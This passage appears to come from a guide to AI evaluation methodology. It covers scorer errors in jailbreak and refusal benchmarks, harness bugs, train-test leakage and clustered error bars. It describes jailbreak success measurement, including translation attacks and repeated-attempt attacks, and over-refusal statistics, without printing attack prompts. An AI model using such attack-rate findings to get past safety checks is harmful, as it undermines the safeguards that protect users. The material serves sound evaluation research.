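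Stronger models will not necessarily solve this problem. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, had no parse failures on MMAD. But its reasoning repeats the list of options, so its score depends on which match the parser keeps. Of the 13 scoring scripts published with MMAD, 11 keep the last match and score the model at 78.4%, while two keep the first and score it at 68.9%.

### Keyword lists and judge models

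Refusal tests have no option letters, so the simplest scorers search for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical scorer of this kind. It counts a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) as successful if the response has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and does not begin with an API error or a notice that the provider blocked the request. The rule is free and instant, which matters with about 215,000 responses to score, but it would count all 100 of Model A's failed calls as refusals. The paper also reports results from a judge model.

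The opposite error occurs when a model fails to comply without using any of the listed phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a judge model using a detailed rubric. Presumably most of the responses were refusals or confused text in the other language, which a list of English phrases would not match.

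This error compounds when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success. If a scorer mistakes a share $f$ of refusals for compliance, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 3\%$ and 100 attempts, this is 95%. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the success rate was 100% according to keyword matching and 50% according to the judge model.

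Gringras compared the two kinds of scorer on 11,622 responses to a refusal benchmark, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two scorers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.35. An earlier version of the study had used the keyword scorer, contrary to its preregistered plan, and Gringras lists what the switch to a judge model did to five exploratory findings:

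| Finding | Keyword scorer | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's shift on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate at which sub-calls leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Differences in how models' safety works | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

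By Gringras's count, the keyword scorer created, reversed or overstated four of the five. Only the finding on over-refusal survived roughly intact.

This comparison assumes that the judge model is closer to the truth, and that needs its own evidence. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department in which models use tools to treat patients, and a judge model decides whether they met many of the grading criteria. Dent rewrote 44 of these criteria as fixed rules that search the log of tool calls, for example to check whether the model ordered a particular drug. The rules and the judge disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In 46 of those, the judge had passed a model for an action that had no successful matching call in the log.

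The fixed rules had a bug too. Some criteria require only that the model attempt an order, and an early rule counted any failed call as an attempt. It passed one run in which the model had repeatedly left out a required field and never produced a valid order. Dent narrowed the rule to count only failed calls caused by the simulator.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that adding structure to an evaluator's task, such as having it assess refusal and answer quality separately, can bring its judgments closer to those of humans. The paper recommends testing evaluators on more than one dataset because their errors vary with the kind of attack.

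### Bugs elsewhere in the harness

A correct scorer still fails if the rest of the harness gives it the wrong input. Dent found six bugs in HealthCraft between its second and eighth pilot versions:

- The evaluator ignored some qualifiers when it compared tool calls with the criteria.
- The tool descriptions shown to the models did not match what the server accepted, so reasonable calls failed.
- Some patient files lacked records that the criteria required.
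- Some prompts included the policy text twice, which pushed out clinical information.
- When the medical knowledge base of 370 conditions was unavailable, the harness silently used a set of five.
- The simulator marked patient transfers as complete before it had logged the receiving hospital's confirmation.

Rescoring the stored runs from version 7 with the corrected evaluator changed 611 verdicts, 602 from "satisfied" to "unsatisfied" and 9 the other way, so the old evaluator had mostly been too lenient. The faults in the tools, by contrast, changed what the models did. According to Dent, GPT-5.4 follows the stated parameter names literally, while Claude Opus 4.6 adapts when it gets an error message, so the faulty tools mainly hurt GPT-5.4. Between versions 7 and 8, Claude's average reward fell from 0.730 to 0.634, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546.

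Claude led in both versions, on average reward and on the share of tasks passed, although Dent calls the change a reordering of the models. Claude's lead shrank from 0.466 to 0.088. Dent made all six fixes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Some harness bugs, like HAL's ungraded episodes, occur where components meet. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* describes code for BBQ that expected the "unknown" answers at fixed positions in a list. The dataset had a different layout, so the code misclassified more than 8,000 items. In a harness described in *Position* (2026), a mismatch between a Python program and the Go server behind it caused every script failure to be recorded as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output missed the bug, which the developers found only by searching the database.

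Two scores that match when they should differ can reveal a bug. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares ways of using several answers to the same question. In one method, Best-of-N, the model picks the best of its own answers. The analysis code ignored the model's choice and took a majority vote over the answers, which is correct for other methods. The researchers noticed the problem only when they computed the accuracy of the model's choices separately. It was 8 to 17 points lower than the Best-of-N score in their main table, which matched the majority-vote score to the decimal place in all four settings.

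### Which way safety evaluations fail

The table below shows the twelve defects that Zhang and colleagues listed. Three concern probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

| | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No refusal rate on unencoded text to compare with | **Inflates apparent safety** |
| 2 | No benign arm | **Inflates apparent safety** |
| 3 | The jailbreak judge reported successful attacks in ordinary answers to harmless requests | Overstates attacks |
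| 4 | The refusal judge counted a repetition of the encoded text as a refusal | **Inflates apparent safety** |
| 5 | Harmful requests were longer than benign ones, so a probe could tell them apart by length | Overstates the probe |
| 6 | Probes passed a significance test on 14 of 15 encodings, but only 2 beat the level seen on unreadable text | Overstates the probe |
| 7 | The code stored "false" for decoding ability it had not measured | **Inflates apparent safety** |
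| 8 | An exact-match rule rejected correct decodings with one wrong word | **Inflates apparent safety** |
| 9 | The researchers tested a probe on the items used to fit it | Overstates the probe |
| 10 | A required check for repeated text never ran on one table, where it would have rejected 4 of 9 results | **Inflates apparent safety** |
| 11 | Nobody had measured whether models could decode the benign requests | Leaves another explanation open |
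| 12 | The code saved verdicts on individual prompts for only one of three conditions | Makes some intervals too wide |

Zhang and colleagues explain the six bolded entries partly by the point, mentioned earlier, that nobody looks for a bug when no attack succeeded. They add that a broken safety evaluation produces this result by default.

The claim about code is too general, because the direction of a scorer's error depends on what it searches for. A scorer that searches for signs of harm, such as a forbidden tool call, reports safety when it breaks. But a scorer that searches for refusal phrases reports a successful attack when it finds none, which is how keyword matching produced the 96.0% figure in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The judge in Defect 3 made a similar error. It reported attacks in 61 to 70% of responses to harmless, unencoded requests, where no attack existed. On harmful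 requests, the success rate it reported was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate, so it was in effect counting every response that was not a refusal as an attack.

Bugs in evaluations that require a model to do something right also tend to produce false "unsafe" verdicts. Both of Gringras's bugs made the frameworks look worse. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents misuse stored information, for example by disclosing one user's data to another. Some of its checks expected an answer in the form "label: value", which no model gave in full. Correcting 19 of these checks changed 39 of 600 verdicts, but not the ranking of models within each type of risk. The default rule also counts a refusal as a failure, even when refusing is the safe response, so the paper includes a second set of scores that gives credit for it.

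Other bugs inflated models' scores without any attack. HealthCraft's evaluator gave credit for criteria that models had not met, and the mismatch between Python and Go turned failures into successes. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) reports a scorer for programming tasks that never ran one benchmark's tests but credited the code as if it had passed.

These cases suggest that the direction of the error depends on the default verdict, which a response gets when the scorer finds nothing or fails to run. Programmers choose this default, often without noticing. Even defect 4 came from a choice, since Zhang and colleagues had instructed the judge to count repetition as refusal. When they gave it only the encoded text in place of a response, it labeled all 1,500 cases as refusals.

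The claim about people is more plausible, but these cases cannot test it because they include only bugs that somebody found. If researchers investigate alarming results more often than reassuring ones, they will find a larger share of the bugs that make models look dangerous than of the bugs that make models look safe. A fair test would be to plant equal numbers of both kinds and compare how often reviewers catch each.

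### A procedure for checking a scorer

Evaluators can start by testing a scorer on responses whose correct verdicts they already know. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a widely used harness that removed the formatting around a mathematical answer before passing it to the parser, which caused the parser to reject some correct answers. The researchers tested the scorer on the benchmark's own reference solutions, which scored only about 70%. Evaluators should also try responses that deserve no credit. For a refusal test, useful inputs include an empty string, an error message, a copy of the prompt and a refusal in another language.

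#### Label a stratified sample by hand

The next step is for people to read and label real responses without seeing the scorer's verdicts. A simple random sample contains few examples of the rarer verdict, so it is better to stratify by sampling separately from the responses scored "complied" and those scored "refused".

Suppose evaluators draw 50 responses from each of Model A's two groups, 200 compliances and 700 refusals. They confirm 45 of the 50 compliances and find that 2 of the 50 refusals actually complied. Scaling each result up to the size of its group gives the estimated number of compliances:

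$$200 \times \frac{45}{50} + 700 \times \frac{2}{50} = 180 + 28 = 208$$

The corrected rate is 208 out of 900, or 23.1%, close to the scorer's 22.2% because the scorer's errors nearly cancel. But 2 out of 50 is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%, or 8 to 94 missed compliances, so the larger group needs more labels.

Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this work takes about one person-day per benchmark. Two people agreed on 38 of the 40 responses they both labelled, and a judge model matched the human label on 127 of 130, so it could label the rest. Zhang and colleagues checked their refusal judge on a stratified sample of 200 responses, but against two other language models rather than people. Such a check can miss errors that all the models share.

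#### Report agreement for each model

A single agreement figure can hide a bias between models. If a model complies at a true rate $p$, and the scorer catches a share $t$ of its compliances and mistakes a share $f$ of its refusals for compliance, the measured rate is

$$m = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose Models A and B both comply 20% of the time, and the scorer correctly identifies 95% of each model's compliant responses. If it mistakes 2% of A's refusals for compliance but 15% of B's, perhaps because B explains its refusals at length, it will report compliance rates of 20.6% for A and 31.0% for B. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge scores them, yet their expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

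*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) checked a pattern-based scorer against about 340 responses read by hand and found that it penalised each version of the model differently. One version's score appeared to collapse to 6.9% on a set of questions, entirely because of a parser bug triggered by how that version phrased its final answer. Agreement between scorers also varies by benchmark. When Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore a sample of responses, kappa was 0.79 overall, but 0.95 on a test of truthfulness and 0.49 on the refusal benchmark.

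Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very common. Dent tested the judge's consistency by having it grade 100 criteria three times each. On the longest runs, its verdicts matched 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.306 because the judge nearly always returned "satisfied", so about 88% agreement was expected by chance. Evaluators should therefore publish $t$ and $f$ for each model alongside kappa.

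#### Rescore under a second rule

Finally, evaluators can rescore the stored responses under a different defensible rule. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing both scores, along with the share of responses that reached the fallback. For Pixtral on MMAD, this would mean reporting 44.4% and 65.6%, with 29% of responses unreadable. The true score may not lie between the two, since both rules can make the same mistake. For a refusal test, the second rule could be a judge model with different instructions. If a conclusion changes with the rule, evaluators need to label more responses by hand.

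Rescoring requires the raw text of every response, its verdict and the version of the scorer that produced that verdict. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* had to withhold a column of results because the researchers had not saved the judge's verdicts on individual prompts. Rescoring cannot repair a fault that changed what the model saw or did, so researchers had to run the models again to fix the results affected by BBQ's missing options and HealthCraft's faulty tools.

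## Keeping test data out of training, tuning and selection

Evaluators who adjust a scorer until it agrees with 100 hand-labelled responses can no longer use those responses to measure its accuracy. The scorer may fit quirks of those 100, so it will probably do worse on new ones. This problem is called leakage, and it spoils the test set, which is the data set aside to estimate performance on new cases. Most safety evaluations don't train a language model, but evaluators still fit other things to data, including judge instructions, probes, decision thresholds and the worked examples in an agent's prompt.

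### Five routes

| Route | Example in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Overlap between training and test items | A dataset contains the same harmful prompt twice, and a random split puts one copy on each side |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Code uses every response to find the 50 activations that best predict refusal, and only then splits the data |
| Selection on the test set | Evaluators try 20 sets of judge instructions and report the accuracy of the best one |
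| Related items on both sides | Three responses to a prompt are in the training data and two are in the test data |
| Answers in the prompt or environment | An agent's worked examples include test tasks, or the agent can look up the answers online |

Related items are easy to overlook in data like Model A's, which has five responses to each prompt. If a programmer trains a classifier to detect compliance and assigns 80% of the responses to training at random, more than 99% of the test responses will have at least one response to the same prompt in the training data. The classifier can then score well by recognising prompts that Model A usually complies with, and it may fail on new prompts.

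### What happened when researchers corrected leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for leakage in research that uses a model's predictive performance as evidence for a scientific claim. A systematic search was impractical because different fields use different names for the same errors, so they collected reviews in which researchers had examined their own field. They found 22 reviews in 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

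Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The count also doesn't measure how common leakage is, since the fields with a published review are not a random sample. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers. The list includes papers with leakage whether or not their conclusions are false.

To see how leakage affects conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed studies that predict civil wars. They found 124 papers and kept the 12 that tested predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and only those four reported that complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression, a much older method. After the leakage was corrected, the complex models did no better in three of the four. In the fourth, their lead in AUC, a measure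 of predictive performance, fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

AUC is short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a monitor for harmful responses has an AUC of 0.85, it ranks the harmful response higher in 85 out of 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless response. Leakage that adds 0.04 to the measured AUC would make this look like 89.

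### How much each route adds

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured several kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For most kinds, Roth ran a correct analysis and a leaky one on the same data splits and took the difference in AUC.

| Route | What the leaky analysis did | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Normalized the columns before splitting | 0.000 |
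| Preprocessing | Replaced each category with its average outcome, computed on all rows | +0.021 |
| Selection | Picked the best of 10 model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Selection | Used the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Overlap | Trained on copied rows, at various rates and with various models | +0.001 to +0.073 |
| Related items | Split one advertising dataset at random instead of by advertisement | +0.01 |
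| Related items | Split 14 datasets at random instead of by date | +0.023 |

Textbooks usually illustrate leakage with normalization, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The correct procedure computes both from the training rows alone. Roth's median dataset has 1,901 rows, of which about 1,521 are used for training at a time. The mean of those rows typically differs from the mean of all 1,901 by

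$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1521}-\frac{1}{1901}} \approx 0.011$$

standard deviations. The shift is tiny and the same for every row, so it hardly changes which rows the classifier ranks above others. Normalization also uses no labels, so it can't reveal any test answers. Replacing a category with its average outcome does use labels. If a category has only two rows, one in the test set, that row's own answer makes up half of the value the classifier sees.

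Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, also found that some kinds of leakage matter more than others, using 600 paired runs on eight datasets. Normalizing all the data first and filling in missing values with column medians had almost no effect. Encoding categories by their average outcome raised the measured score by 0.024, choosing columns with the help of test labels raised it by 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015. For the encoding test, Sharma added a column of random categories unrelated to the outcome, so any gain from it was false. In a follow-up with logistic regression, the gain fell from 0.059 with about two rows per category to 0.006 with fifty.

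The result for missing values seems to conflict with the civil war studies, one of which went wrong by filling in missing values in the training and test data together. The difference may come from how the values were filled in. A column median carries little information about any one row, but a value predicted from the other columns can carry much more, especially if the outcome is one of those columns.

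Roth's figure of 0.040 for selection is rough. It compares the selected configuration with one picked at random, so part of the gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is noise at the median dataset size, assuming that differences between random seeds are pure noise. But the paper gives the gain from picking the best of ten seeds as 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, and with the lower figure noise would explain only about 40%. The leaky analysis also had an AUC 0.021 lower than the correct one when there was only one configuration to choose from, though the two should have matched on average. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should have averaged out over 2,047 datasets.

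The small effects may not hold for language models. Roth's median dataset has 18 columns, while a probe may read several thousand activations from 200 prompts. Choosing columns before splitting added 0.001 on ordinary datasets, but it added 0.018 on average when there was more than one column for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 when there were about as many columns as rows. In a separate experiment, selection also had a larger effect on small datasets, adding 0.068 with 200 rows and 0.039 with 10,000.

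### Choosing the best of K variants

Suppose evaluators write 20 versions of a judge model's instructions and test each on the same 200 hand-labelled responses. Suppose also that the versions are equally good, and each would agree with the human labels 80% of the time in the long run. On 200 responses, the measured agreement varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

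Some versions will score above 80% and some below, and the evaluators keep the highest. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

$$E[\text{best of } K] \approx 80\% + m_K\,\sigma$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is 1.87, so the winner should score about 85.3%, even though it is no better than the rest.

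| Versions tried | Expected best score on 200 responses | Expected best score on 2,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 82.2% |

In practice the inflation is smaller, because the versions tend to get the same responses wrong. If the scores of every pair of versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the score of the best of 20 versions is inflated by 2.6 points instead of 5.3.

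Now the evaluators test the winner on 200 fresh responses. Its luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so its expected score is 80%. The actual score can still be off by about 5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The second set only works once, because if the evaluators dislike the new score and go back to try another version, they are selecting on that set as well.

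This mistake is easy to make in ordinary code. Roth's companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), gives the example of a short loop that trains a logistic regression and a random forest and prints the test AUC of each. Every line is correct, and the error occurs when the researcher reports the higher AUC. Researchers can avoid it by splitting the data into three parts. They train the models on one part, compare them on a second, called the validation set, and score the winner once on the third.

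### Cases from AI evaluation

The clearest case of test answers in a prompt comes from TAU-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. Its official code repository includes a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contains a few worked examples. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $1,000 running this agent on the airline tasks with several models. They then searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for specified behaviour in transcripts, and found that the file of worked examples contained tasks from the test set. They dropped all of the agent's results.

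Searching the example file for the text of each test task would probably have found the leak before the first run, with almost no effort. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the leak would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis, which may be true of their own process, since the leak was not visible in the accuracy scores. Log analysis is more useful when the agent comes across the answers during the run. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, the same team found eight cases where an agent had located the correct answer in the published dataset or in a paper.

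Zhang and colleagues used a probe to test whether a model understood an encoded request, but they scored the probe on the same items they had used to fit it. When they tested it on held-out items, they found that it had learned to recognise the individual requests, which invalidated one of their results.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. The probe gave the test text the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong, and its accuracy at one layer of the model was 24.4%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Keeping pairs together raised that layer's accuracy to 56%. The best layer reached about 88%, so researchers who used the leaky scores to choose a layer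 could have chosen badly.

### Automated checks

| Check | Leaks it can find | Leaks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes across splits | Exact copies | Copies with any change in wording |
| Search for near-duplicates | Lightly edited copies | Paraphrases, translations and related items with different wording |
| Split by task family | Repeated samples and variants of one template | Families that nobody has identified |
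| Shuffle the labels | Preprocessing that uses test labels, selection inside the code, scoring on fitted items | Confounds such as length, and choices that people made by hand |
| Log every access to the test set | Repeated scoring and selection | Access outside the logged code |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts have identical hashes. A program can hash every item and stop if a hash appears in both the training and the test data. An extra space or a different capital letter changes the hash, so the program should first standardise spacing and capitalisation. To check worked examples and judge instructions, the program should search the prompt for the text of each test item, because the hash of a whole prompt won't match the hash of an item inside it.

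To find near-duplicates, a program can break each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences from two texts, their similarity is the share of all the sequences that occur in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A high similarity threshold can miss near-duplicates when prompts are short. A 20-word prompt has 16 five-word sequences, and changing a word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 11 of 21 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.52, so a threshold of 0.8 would miss the match even though only one word differs.

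Splitting by family means assigning whole groups to one side of the split, such as all responses to a prompt or all tasks built from a template. The program can then check that no group label appears on both sides. This requires group labels, but Roth notes that most public benchmark datasets have lost the columns that identify people or other units. Kapoor and Narayanan think the general problem is hard because researchers often don't know how their data points depend on each other.

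#### Shuffled labels

For this check, the program randomly shuffles the labels among the items and reruns the whole analysis, including preprocessing and selection. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the items, so the average AUC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher average indicates leakage. The check would have exposed Zhang and colleagues' mistake, because a probe that reads several thousand activations can usually fit 200 random labels perfectly, and theirs would have scored near 1.

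Shuffling labels item by item misses copies and related items, because each one gets its own random label and recognising it doesn't help the classifier. If the program instead gives every member of a family of related items the same random label, a classifier that recognises families will score above 0.5 when members of the same family are on both sides of the split.

Researchers also use shuffled labels as a significance test, checking whether the real score beats the shuffled ones. Passing this test does not show that a probe measures what it is supposed to. In Zhang and colleagues' data, harmful requests averaged 86 characters and benign ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.654. Shuffling breaks the label's link to length as well as to meaning, so a probe that uses only length will still beat the shuffled scores. The team therefore added the stricter comparison with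 unreadable text, which most of the probes failed.

#### A log of test set access

The program can record the date, code version and score each time it uses the test labels. Evaluators can then use the number of entries as $K$ to estimate how much selection may have inflated the best score. Roth's software won't score the same test set twice in a session, but Roth acknowledges that a researcher can get around this by splitting the data again in a new session. A log can't record that someone read the test responses and then rewrote the judge's instructions.

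*Data Leakage*, from the documentation for the software tool DataEval, points out that several types of leakage are errors in how researchers build the pipeline. A scan of the finished data files won't find these. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers also answer 21 written questions about how they separated the data and why each input is legitimate. They report that the questions would have revealed the leakage in all four civil war papers, whereas reading the papers alone would not. Readers have to trust the researchers' answers unless they can check the code.

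#### Contamination during pretraining

None of these checks can rule out that the language model saw the test items during its original training. Evaluators can't compare hashes with training data that the developer keeps private, and any exposure happened before their own code ran. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, because a model that has memorised the real answers will score at chance against random ones. Roth says the software's safeguards cannot detect this kind of contamination.

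In a refusal test, a model trained on a public set of harmful prompts might refuse those prompts and comply with new ones. Evaluators can write new prompts on the same topics, keep them private, and compare the refusal rates. A lower rate on the new prompts would suggest contamination, but the new prompts might just be less obviously harmful. METR's test without public tasks has the same ambiguity.

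## Handling repeated samples and many comparisons

Suppose the evaluators rerun Model A's 100 failed calls and get 100 refusals, so 200 of its 1,000 responses comply. To say how precise this 20% rate is, they need its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The usual formula for a proportion gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 1.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

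A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 17.5% to 22.5%. The formula assumes 1,000 independent responses, but the evaluators have five responses to each of 200 prompts.

### How clustering widens an interval

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

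$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{D} \times SE$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5 and one response to a prompt complies, another response to that prompt complies 60% of the time instead of 20%. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, the standard error is 2.19 points, and the interval runs from 15.7% to 24.3%. The 1,000 responses give about the same precision as 333 independent ones.

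Evaluators don't need to know $\rho$ to get this result. They can average the five verdicts for each prompt and compute the standard error from the 200 averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that also works for clusters of different sizes. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

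where $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of responses. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them, so responses that err in the same direction count for more. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

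The variance of Model A's rate comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from variation between responses to the same prompt. More repeats per prompt reduce only the second part. With $\rho = 0.5$, the two parts are equal when each prompt gets a single response.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 response each | 200 | 2.83 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 responses each | 1,000 | 2.19 points |
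| 200 prompts, 50 responses each | 10,000 | 2.02 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 1,000 | 1.26 points |

These figures apply if the estimand is Model A's compliance rate on prompts like these 200. If it is the rate on exactly these 200 prompts, differences between prompts add no uncertainty, and the standard error is 0.89 points. The naive standard error of 1.26 points is wrong for both estimands. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the uncertainty from the choice of prompts data noise and the uncertainty from sampling responses prediction noise, and argues that most evaluations need to count both because people care about the underlying ability. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, also treat the two rates as separate estimands.

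### The cluster bootstrap and its limits

The cluster bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling. The program draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it takes all five responses to each. It computes the compliance rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. A program that draws 1,000 individual responses instead of 200 prompts also runs without an error, but its interval is too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters for this reason.

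A cluster can include more than one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. In one experiment, counting every response separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

The bootstrap also needs enough clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set.

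| Templates behind the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

In a second test, Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from a few software repositories. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because every resample then contains the same tasks and the interval has no width. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widens the naive interval by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. This brought coverage to 93–98% for average success rates on the concentrated designs, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. That failure matters for safety evaluations because an attacker with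 many attempts also needs only one success.

Formulas for clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8 to 12%. Model A's 200 prompts are enough clusters, but 15 long agent tasks would be too few.

Even without clustering, the formulas above can be unreliable for small samples because they rely on the normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model complies with none of 50 independent prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1% and handles proportions near zero better.

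The scorer can also make results dependent. If one judge model grades all 1,000 responses, its strictness affects every verdict, and adding prompts does not average this out. Messing analyzed AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated safety rate, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's simulations, naive intervals contained the true value less often as the number of prompts grew, because the intervals narrowed while the judge's bias remained. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

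### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose Model B, given the same 200 prompts five times each, complies 25% of the time and also has a $\rho$ of 0.5. Its standard error is 2.37 points. If the evaluators treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is

$$\sqrt{2.19^2 + 2.37^2} \approx 3.23 \text{ points}$$

and the interval runs from −1.3 to 11.3 points, so the difference could be zero. But the models probably find many of the same prompts hard to refuse. If $r$ is the correlation between their average scores on each prompt, the paired standard error is

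$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If A's and B's per-prompt averages have a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 2.05 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 9.0 points. Without pairing, the evaluators would need about 500 prompts instead of 200 for the same precision. To use the pairing, they can subtract A's average from B's on each prompt and compute the standard error of the 200 differences.

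A chart that shows a separate interval for each model can mislead readers because, like the unpaired formula, it ignores the pairing. The paired interval for the difference between A and B excludes zero, but the separate intervals for A (15.7% to 24.3%) and B (20.4% to 29.6%) overlap, which might suggest that the models don't differ.

Pairing can also introduce a silent error. If the program sorts A's and B's results differently and subtracts them row by row, the average difference is still exactly 5 points, but the correlation is lost, so the interval becomes roughly as wide as the unpaired one.

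Sampling each prompt repeatedly can help more in a paired comparison of two models than in estimating one model's rate. Subtracting the models' scores on each prompt cancels much of the variation between prompts, and Wang found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single responses needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many responses lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

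### Eight cases, three repeats

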